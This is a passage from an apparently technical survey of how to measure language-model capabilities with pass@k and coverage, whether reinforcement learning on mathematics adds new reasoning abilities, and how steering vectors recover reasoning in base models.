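Testers usually don't know $p$, so Chen and colleagues drew $n=200$ samples for each problem and counted the correct ones, $c$. Now suppose someone picks $k$ of the $n$ samples at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible selections, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only wrong answers. The share of selections with at least one correct answer is therefore

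$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With $n=200$, $c=2$ and $k=100$, a selection fails only if it leaves out both correct samples. It leaves out the first with probability 100/200 and, if it does, leaves out the second with probability 99/199, so the estimate is $1-\frac{100}{200}\times\frac{99}{199}\approx0.75$.

A simpler method is to put the observed success rate, 2/200, into $1-(1-p)^k$, which gives 0.63, but its estimates are too low on average. Suppose $p$ is 1%, so that pass@100 is about 0.63. Some batches of 200 samples will contain no correct answers and others four or five. Across all possible batches, the simpler method averages about 0.55, while the estimator averages 0.63.

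The results also depend on background conditions such as temperature and the token limit. For one smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because the variety from a higher temperature helps only when there are many attempts. The token limit can also make a large difference, because attempts that stop before reaching an answer count as failures. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that a small reasoning model reached the limit on 30.6% of its attempts when it was set at 8,000 tokens, but on only 5.6% at 32,000.

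### Ten thousand attempts

*Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), made coverage prominent. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models on two sets of maths word problems, a set of formal proofs and a set of competition programming problems. They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with a harness for editing code, 250 attempts at each of a set of real software repairs. Coverage rose with the number of attempts on all five tasks. They then tried smaller and weaker models on two of the tasks, MATH (competition maths) and CodeContests (competition programming).

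| Model | Problems | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | software repairs | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| all eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

With 250 attempts, a weaker model solved more of the software repair problems than the best system at the time, which solved 43% in one attempt. For the Llama and Gemma models, each tenfold increase in attempts raised the share of problems solved at least once by roughly the same amount over much of the range.

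These smooth curves are surprising, because the chance of failing any one problem falls very quickly. A model that solves a problem half the time has less than a 1% chance of failing it seven times in a row. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the slow overall rise by the problems with very low success rates. To take a simple case, suppose that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing all $k$ attempts is then

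$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

In this example, reducing the share of unsolved problems to 1% takes 99 attempts, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 999. So a steadily rising coverage curve reflects how many problems of each difficulty are in the set, not improvement in the model between attempts. Extending the curve safely requires assumptions about the hardest problems, because 10,000 samples are too few to measure a success rate far below 1 in 10,000.

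More attempts sometimes solve no more problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) describes ten very hard maths problems that GPT-5 had failed to solve in 32 runs. GPT-5 then made 100 more attempts at each and solved none. At 95% confidence, 132 failures on a problem rule out a success rate above about 2% on that problem under the conditions tested. Newer models have done better on such problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the hardest tier within ten runs, and that one of those runs solved a problem no model had solved before.

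### Picking the right answer

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, but a user with 10,000 conflicting answers still has to choose one. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and a combination of the two. Over the same increase in samples, the method that improved most went from choosing the right answer on 40.50% of problems to 41.41%. If the right answer to a hard problem appears once in 500 samples, drawing more samples won't make it the most common one.

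*ScaleDiag* (2026) found the same pattern with far fewer samples when it tested whether models could find the right place to click on a screen. Eight attempts raised coverage by 5 to 11 percentage points over a single attempt at temperature zero, but choosing the most central of the eight click locations changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% if they chose the program with the highest average token probability, and 77.5% if they chose one that passed the tests. The model and the samples were the same in both cases, so the 33-point difference came from using the tests to choose.

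A checker that chooses one of $k$ answers contributes at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. For 1,024 answers the limit is 10 bits, which is about what it takes to pick out one integer between 0 and 999. If the correct answer is such an integer, the checker could in principle supply all of it while the model merely lists numbers.

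One success in 1,024 attempts is much better evidence of ability in programming than in a test with short numerical answers. Specifying a text of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes up to 780 bits ($50\times\log_2 50{,}000$). A correct program may need fewer, since many different programs can be correct and much of any program is routine. But a checker that picks one of 1,024 attempts supplies only 10 bits, so the model would still have to supply most of the information.

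All of this assumes the checker is right. Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability $t$ and a wrong program that passes the tests with probability $f$. If it keeps trying until something passes, the result is correct with probability $t/(t+f)$, however many attempts it takes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry until a program passed Codex's original tests, then applied much stricter ones. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first tests but failed the stricter ones. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

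The model can also check its own samples. Gemini 1.5 Pro did this in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), and its results kept improving with more sampling and checking. When this works, the information needed to choose among the samples comes from the model's own weights, so it is fairer to credit the model with the result. A harness still has to collect the samples and prompt the model to check them.

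### What a guesser would score

A program that guesses at random answers a four-option question correctly at least once in 10 tries about 94% of the time ($1-0.75^{10}$). For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results. Random guessing can also succeed on questions without listed options. If the answer can be any of 1,000 integers, the program guesses it within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time ($1-0.999^{1024}$).

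The AIME, an American school maths competition, has answers of this kind. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), before any of the reinforcement learning that the paper studies, a Qwen model solved 23 of the 30 problems from 2025 at least once in 1,024 attempts, and a Gemma model solved 20. A random guesser would solve 19 on average, and 23 or more about one time in ten. The models may well have solved some of the problems often and by sound reasoning, but nobody can tell from their coverage whether they did.

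In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) tested a program that guesses answers to the MATH problems from *Large Language Monkeys* without reading the questions. It tries the answers to the training problems, starting with the most common, and within 1,000 guesses per problem it found the right answer to 73% of the test problems. Every Pythia model did worse, including Pythia-160M, which reached 57% with 10,000 samples. The comparison slightly favours the guessing program, because it never repeats an answer and a model often does.

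Llama-3-70B easily beat the guesser, solving 97% of the problems at least once in 1,000 attempts. But when Yona and colleagues kept only ten of its answers to each problem and replaced the other 990 with guesses, the score was still 91%. They suspect that models either can solve a problem, in which case a few samples are enough, or can't do much better than informed guessing.

They also read ten of Pythia-12B's correct answers and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one, the model got from "10 = 4x" to "x = 5", which happened to be the right answer. Stronger models working on easier problems do much better. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to school-level word problems, and over 90% had valid reasoning. They also found a problem whose official answer was wrong. The 8B model gave that answer at least three times and got credit for it. The larger 70B model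 never gave it in 10,000 attempts, so it missed full coverage.

Guessing probably also explains much of the difference between Pythia's 57% on MATH and its zero on CodeContests, because a model can guess a correct maths answer much more easily than a whole correct program. Brown and colleagues suggest that Pythia had seen too little code in training, which may also be true.

### Checking the reasoning or requiring reliability

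Since wrong reasoning can produce right answers, one remedy is to check the reasoning too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose *CoT-Pass@K*, which uses the same estimator but replaces $c$ with the number of samples in which both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. They had a smaller model check each solution several times. On AIME problems, the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, which matters when comparing base models with models trained by reinforcement learning.

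This measure assumes that having an ability means reaching the answer by valid written steps. That is reasonable for a proof, but a model that does part of the calculation internally, as DeepSeek V3 did over filler tokens, might reach the answer properly and still explain it badly. The judge's mistakes also add up. If it wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 flawed solutions with correct answers. Wen and colleagues reduce this risk by also reporting results that count a solution only if it passed every check. Even then, a problem counts as solved if just one solution in 1,024 is sound.

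In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) instead require a minimum success rate on each problem. Their measure, *Cover@τ*, is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a proportion $\tau$ of its attempts. Suppose that one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50% on a single attempt, but with $\tau=0.8$ the first scores zero and the second scores 50%.

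If $G(\tau)$ is the Cover@τ score, coverage turns out to be a weighted average of it:

$$\text{coverage at }k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

For $k=1{,}024$, about 64% of the weight falls on values of $\tau$ below 1 in 1,000, the success rate of randomly guessing an integer from 0 to 999. Coverage at such large $k$ therefore depends mainly on whether the model ever succeeds, and very little on how often it does.

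Using Cover@τ to measure ability assumes that ability means reliable success under the conditions tested. This excludes models that guess, as long as $\tau$ is well above the guessing rate, but the score can depend heavily on the $\tau$ an evaluator chooses. On maths problems that differed from a set of training problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 14.9% with $\tau=0.2$ and 1.1% with $\tau=0.8$.

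### Between one in two and one in a million

A success rate above zero can't be enough to show that a model has a capability, because even UNIFORM, the imaginary program that picks tokens at random, would meet that standard on every task.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) suggests asking whether successes are common enough to find with a feasible number of attempts. The answer then depends on money. In *Large Language Monkeys*, one attempt at a software repair with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 cost about 0.7 cents. At that price, a success would cost about 1.4 cents on average if the model succeeded half the time, and about $7,200 if it succeeded once in a million attempts. Someone who needed only one way into a computer network, and could test each attempt automatically, might be willing to pay that. But the price of computing can halve without any change to the model, so a feasible budget is a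 better guide to what people can get out of a model than to what the model can do.

A very low success rate can also have different causes. One model might almost never start a solution the right way but nearly always finish it correctly when it does, like a far more extreme version of Olmo with "Okay". Another might have to make 20 yes-or-no decisions and make each one by chance, so that it gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts ($2^{20}\approx1.05$ million). It is natural to say that the first model has an ability it hardly ever uses and that the second has no ability at all. But if their success rates are equal, they have the same pass@k for every $k$. Sampling from a fixed prompt and counting correct answers therefore can't determine where, between one success in two and one in a million, an ability begins.

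## Reinforcement learning on mathematics: whether the trained model solves anything new

Reinforcement learning can turn a solution that a model finds once in fifty attempts into one that it finds almost every time. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answers, so nobody has to score them by hand. The model writes a group of solutions to each practice problem, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the push that makes solution $i$ more or less probable is

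$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one solution in eight is correct, it gets a push of about +2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and nothing gets a push. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems therefore give the algorithm nothing to learn from.

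Reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions the model has already produced, so it might seem unable to give the model any new ability. One way to check is to look for problems that a trained model solves but its base model doesn't, however many attempts it gets.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, on a large scale. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. They tested the models on six sets of problems, from school-level GSM8K to the AIME competition, with up to 128 or 1,024 attempts at each problem. Both versions got the same prompt, with no worked examples.

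The trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two stronger trained models began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 and still lost the lead. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in maths problems with pictures, where the starting models already had some post-training.

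They also followed one 7-billion-weight Qwen model through its training, on both the practice problems and separate test problems from the same collection:

| Training steps | Practice, 1 attempt | Practice, 256 attempts | Test, 1 attempt | Test, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
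| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model starts with a 5% success rate on each of ten problems, and training raises eight of these rates to 90% and lowers two to zero. Its average success rate rises from 5% to 72%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it now solves eight instead of ten.

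On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that its starting model had solved, and solved one that its starting model had not. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and are limited by it. However, a model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, so they think imitating a teacher can add abilities that reinforcement learning did not.

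Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes all the tests. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it solved, and found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. However, Wen and colleagues count an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, and found that this stricter rule can change the comparison between the base and trained models.

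Even in Yue and colleagues' own results, the base model doesn't always overtake the trained one. When they trained a Qwen model with six different algorithms, all six trained versions scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). These differences are small, and the base model could already solve nearly every problem on that test. Still, they show that the broad claim about limits depends on which problems and training runs one looks at.

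### Gains and losses on single problems

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model and a 12-billion-weight Gemma model on 48,000 maths problems. They gave each model 1,024 attempts at each test problem before and after training. On AIME 2025, the number of problems solved at least once rose from 23 to 25 out of 30 for Qwen and fell from 20 to 18 for Gemma. On AIME 2024, it fell from 27 to 25 for Qwen.

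These changes are too small to show that coverage really rose or fell. In each of the two Qwen comparisons, two problems changed status, both in the same direction. If gains and losses were equally likely, two changes would go in the same direction half the time. The table gives Qwen's correct answers to these four problems and to two programming problems, for which Cheng and colleagues used a version also trained on code.

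| Problem | Correct before training, of 1,024 | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025: area of a curved region | 0 | 24 |
| AIME 2025: remainder from a long recurrence | 0 | 1 |
| AIME 2024: placing chips on a grid | 3 | 0 |
| AIME 2024: colouring an octagon | 1 | 0 |
| Programming: summing differences between pairs | 375 | 0 |
| Programming: switching on lamps | 0 | 74 |

The area problem is the best evidence of a gain on the AIME. The original model failed all 1,024 attempts, which puts its success rate below about 0.3%, while the trained model succeeded 24 times, a rate near 2.3%. That is a large improvement, but the original rate could have been one in a thousand or one in a billion.

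The largest loss was on the problem of summing differences, which the base model solved more than a third of the time, in one case by sorting the numbers first. After training, every program the model wrote ran out of time. The programs were probably going through the pairs of numbers one by one, and 100,000 numbers make about five billion pairs. A hint to sort the numbers might well bring the old method back, in which case training masked the ability without removing it. Across all 377 programming problems, this model lost 22 and gained 12, while its success rate on one attempt rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

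Cheng and colleagues explain both gains and losses by supposing that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training on some problems makes the strategies that work there more likely on all problems. Coverage rises on problems where a useful strategy used to be rare, and falls on problems that need a strategy the training has made less likely. Neither change requires a new strategy. In a separate comparison on 240 questions, the trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. About 13% of its solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 solutions to the same question, but 16 solutions are too few to tell whether a strategy is new or only rare.

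The case that the model already had the ability before training is much stronger on easy problems. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen maths model got wrong at temperature zero before a short training run and right afterwards. They then sampled the original model 64 times on each problem. It solved 78% of them within 8 attempts, 97% within 32, and all 29 within 64.

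The base model already solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average, so training had mostly turned a fairly common correct answer into the model's default answer. The result is little evidence about problems that the base model almost never solves, because a short training run on school-level maths would hardly ever make the model solve one by default.

Some of the gain in another of their experiments came from the format of the answer. The checker wanted the answer inside a particular marker, which a small Qwen chat model used in only 9% of its replies. Short training raised this to 53%, and the score rose from 5% to 17.5%, while accuracy without regard to the marker changed much less. When Du and colleagues continued for another 2,000 steps, that accuracy did improve, from 30% to 41%. (They also looked at what changed in the model's activations, which is separate evidence.)

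### Longer training, search agents and a teacher

Liu, Diao and colleagues had already argued for longer training in *ProRL* (2025). They reported that prolonged reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves, generally with larger gains on tasks where the starting model did badly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports a similar result on a puzzle called BoxNet, where training on mathematics raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

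More training steps alone probably aren't the reason, because coverage fell steadily over the 450 steps that Yue and colleagues measured. The number of problems the base model can already solve also matters. If it solves 27 of 30 problems in at least one sample each, training can add at most three and could lose any of the 27.

Yue and colleagues suggested that training might go further if models acted over several turns and learned from the results. Databricks AI Research's *KARL* (2026) describes such a case. The team trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to search a collection of documents repeatedly and write an answer from what it found. On a set of biomedical questions graded with partial credit, the trained model's best score in two attempts was higher on average than the original model's best in sixteen.

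For a different set of questions, the team sorted the training questions by how often the original model answered them correctly in 16 attempts, and trained only on those it sometimes got right. Of the questions the original model had never got right, the trained model could solve 37.2% at least some of the time. None of the questions the original model had always got right became unsolvable. The team takes this as direct evidence that training expanded the model's capabilities.

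Sixteen attempts are too few to support that conclusion. If the original model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of failing all sixteen attempts, so running the same model again would have moved some questions out of the "unsolved" group. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base models often needed far more than sixteen attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

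A more informative experiment in *KARL* shows where the improvement came from. When a search gets too long, the agent has to summarise its own history and carry on from the summary. The original model scored 44% when it did both the searching and the summarising. The score rose to 54% when the trained model did only the summarising, 46% when it did only the searching, and 57% when it did both. Most of the gain therefore came from better summaries, which the original model could already search well enough to use but didn't write.

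Cai and colleagues set out to extend a model's limits. In each of three rounds, they sampled the model up to 256 times per practice problem and picked 20 problems near the edge of what it could do, half of them just beyond it. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20, then used reinforcement learning on a wider set. Across five models and three tests, coverage at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

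Base models failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases, counting each problem once for each model. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these cases but no longer solved 38 others that they had solved before, so the number of unsolved cases fell to 350.

This is good evidence that a model's limits can move, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the teacher supplied solutions the model had not found. Some of the base scores are also suspiciously low. One model already trained for long reasoning scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. If a token limit cut off its solutions, training could have raised coverage partly by making them shorter.

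### Putting known skills together

With real maths problems, nobody knows exactly what a model learned before reinforcement learning began. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this difficulty by first teaching models individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$. In this first stage, the models saw no examples of one function applied to the result of another. After reinforcement learning on such combinations, the models could handle combinations they had not seen.

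The training also helped with a different task. A model that knew that task's individual skills got better at combining them, although it had never practised combining them there. Yuan and colleagues found neither effect when they used the same data for ordinary next-token training, which makes it unlikely that the models were just storing more answers.

Other experiments have had less success. In *Select and Improve* (2026), each problem is a chain of small calculations in a finite number system, and each calculation needs the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations worked well if the model had first seen worked examples with two. Without those examples it brought no improvement, although the model could do each calculation separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on two separate maths skills often gave over 69% accuracy on each,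 but in almost all cases the model still failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that needed an unfamiliar strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

Training on combinations seems to matter more than training on the parts. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins ordinary maths problems by making the answer to one a number in the next. The smallest of its four models reached 40% accuracy on chains of three problems after training on the original problems, and 69% after training on pairs. For the largest model, accuracy rose from 58% to 78%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combinations also improves the single skills, but that training on single skills may not be enough for a model to combine them.

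A model that succeeds on longer chains might only have learned to keep going for longer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They sorted solutions by structure. For instance, $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ divides into two equal halves, while in $a-(b\times(c+d))$ each operation is nested inside the previous one. Trained models succeeded with structures that were absent from their training, so they had learned more than how to keep going. They mastered the balanced structures first and remained unreliable on structures like the second example, where the model has to write $a$ before it has worked out what to subtract from it.

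### Having the parts and finding the whole

Qu argues that these results conflict less than they seem to, because the models started in different states. Qu measures two things before reinforcement learning: how reliably the model carries out each component skill when someone tells it which one to use, and whether it ever produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. This gives three regimes:

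- *Amplification*: the model has the skills and sometimes produces whole solutions. Reinforcement learning makes them more frequent, so most of the gain appears with few attempts.
- *Composition-limited*: the model has the skills but almost never puts them together. Reinforcement learning works only if a few complete solutions turn up during training.
- *Acquisition-limited*: the model lacks at least one of the skills, so it usually needs other training first.

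Qu tested the idea on three small models using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. F turns 12345 into 23451, and G then turns that into 53451. Each test problem used two to four operations, including both F and G. The table shows how often two of the models solved these problems in one attempt, before and after the same reinforcement learning.

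| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% |

After separate training on F and G, both models could do each operation perfectly, but neither solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Gemma then learned to combine the two operations, but Qwen did not. Qu found in the training records that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave it enough successes to start learning from.

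The models that learned F and then 300 combinations used G correctly inside some complete solutions but nearly always failed when Qu asked for G alone. This is a problem for the scheme, because a test of separate skills can miss one that the model has. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the skills predicts anything that sampling whole solutions doesn't. The operations are also far simpler than the steps of a real proof, and people can divide a proof into steps in many ways.

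### Is a new combination a new ability?

Those who think reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities can easily explain why base models catch up, and why the original model could already solve all 29 problems that short training fixed. They can also explain losses, since a model that favours one strategy will use others less. Those who think reinforcement learning can add abilities can accept all of this for problems that the base model sometimes solved. Their better evidence is Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice in combining some skills helped models combine others. The first group can explain that finding only by counting the ability to combine skills as already present in models that didn't show it.

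Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, but it can still teach a model to solve problems that the base model would almost never solve, because each round of training starts from the current model rather than the base model. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 10% of the time. It solves two-step problems once in a hundred attempts, which is often enough to learn from, but would solve a ten-step problem only once in ten billion. If practice on two-step problems raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will solve about 35% of ten-step problems ($0.9^{10}\approx0.35$). The base model's nonzero chance of solving a ten-step problem doesn't show that it already had the capability, since UNIFORM, which picks tokens at random, has a nonzero chance too.

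Having all the parts of an ability can't be enough to have the ability. Anyone who knows how the chess pieces move has every part of a grandmaster's game without being able to play like one. But doing F and then G is much simpler than playing chess well, and it would be odd to say that a person who could do both operations needed a new ability to do one after the other. Qu's models had practised only single operations, so they may have failed only because they had learned to stop after one. If a prompt asking for F, and then for G on the result, had been enough to produce whole solutions, the combined ability would have been latent in the ordinary sense that a suitable input brings it out.

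If no such prompt works, it is more accurate to call the combination new, even when the model needs very little training to learn it. If a lucky success were enough to call it latent, Gemma would have the ability and Qwen would lack it, based on 6 practice problems in 2,000. A better guide to what the training added is how far the learning spreads. If a model improves only on the combinations it practised, it has learned those combinations. Yuan and colleagues' models improved on a task where they had practised no combinations, so they had probably learned something more general about using one result as the input to the next step.

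## A base model steered to reason from the inside

If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to use abilities it already has, researchers should be able to bring out those abilities without changing the base model's weights. They could look for a better prompt or change the numbers the model computes while it writes.

The results that a transformer's layers pass up the stack are long lists of numbers, called *activations*. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, has 1,536 of them per layer at each position. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model runs:

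$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the original list, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to add it. The later layers then work from $h'$, and the weights stay the same. A simple way to get a steering vector is to average a model's activations just before it does something, such as going back to check its work, and subtract its average activations overall. Adding the difference often makes that behaviour more common.

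### Building a hybrid of two models

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used steering vectors to study what *reasoning models*, which have post-training for long written reasoning, learn that their base models lack. They compared nine pairs of models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and followed the same steps for each pair:

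1. **Find the kinds of reasoning step.** They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its solutions. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each average as a combination of a few directions from a fixed set. The set had only 5 to 15 directions, so each one served as a category of sentence. Another language model named the categories from examples, with names like "Problem Decomposition".
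2. **Fit a vector for each kind.** They fed the reasoning model's solutions to the base model and found the positions where the base model's most likely next token differed from the one in the solution. For each category, they adjusted a vector until adding it made the solution's tokens more likely. A small extra network learned how strongly to add the vector at each position.
3. **Let the reasoning model decide when to use them.** Both models read the text written so far. If they agree on the next token, the program writes it. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the base model produces the next token with that category's vector added.

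In one problem, a quadratic $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for all $x$ from 0 to 1, and the task is to find the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, got it wrong without steering. When steered on about 12% of tokens, it first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried other values, and found $8x^2-8x+1$, which gives the correct answer, 17.

### Two kinds of training, two results

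Four of the reasoning models, the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, were trained with reinforcement learning alone. Four others, the R1-Distill models, were trained on worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and the share of the gap between base and reasoning model that each hybrid recovered.

| Reasoning model | Base, MATH500 | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered, MATH500 | Gap recovered, GSM8K |
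|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 83% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 71% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 88% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 32% |
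| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 29% |

With a third set of maths problems included, Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of about 76% for the ORZ models, with about 5 to 12% of tokens steered. For the R1-Distill models they report about 11%, although the figures for the four individual pairs average closer to 8%. The R1-Distill hybrids steered more tokens, between 12% and 24%.

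The three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B are the fairest to compare, because they share a base model and reached similar scores. Steering raised the base model to 82% on MATH500 in the ORZ hybrid, but only to 66% in the other two. The 1.5B models are harder to compare, because the distilled one started from a different base model and scored much higher.

The recovery also depended on using the right vectors. In tests on two ORZ pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Picking categories at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrids worse than the base models.

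Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, where a *mechanism* is an operation such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own solutions, so it favours steps that the base model can already take. Imitating another model may require steps that the base model has never learned, and a vector can't trigger a mechanism the model lacks. The results for larger distilled models fit this explanation, since a larger base model may already have more of the teacher's mechanisms. The first version of the paper (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reported recovery of up to 91% and concluded more broadly that post-training in general teaches models when to reason.

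The low recovery for distilled models is weak evidence that their training installed new mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they may have failed to find good steering vectors. In the R1-Distill-14B hybrid, 82% of the steering on MATH500 used a single category, "Problem Restatement", so the experiment hardly tested whether the base model could do anything else the reasoning model did.

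Although the average for reinforcement learning was high, the two larger ORZ hybrids did not recover 40–50% of the gap on MATH500. A better prompt might also have produced some of the gains they did make. Venhoff and colleagues told the reasoning models to reason step by step but gave the base models only the question, so that the prompt wouldn't cause the reasoning they wanted to attribute to the vectors. In a separate experiment by Du and colleagues, adding worked examples to the prompt raised a model's GSM8K score from 40% to 75% before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 76% without examples.

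*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same worry. It reports that steering a few of a model's internal features made the model reason even when the prompt discouraged this, but helped little once the model was already reasoning. Steering may therefore have much the same effect as the opening "Okay".

### A direction that only the trained model uses

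A base model can also contain a representation that a reasoning model uses but the base model can't. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies *backtracking*, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". The paper uses Llama-3.1-8B and the R1-Distill model built on it, the pair for which Venhoff's hybrid recovered almost nothing.

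Both models read the same solutions, written by the reasoning model. For each model, Ward and colleagues averaged the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking sentence and subtracted the average over the solutions as a whole. The two resulting vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

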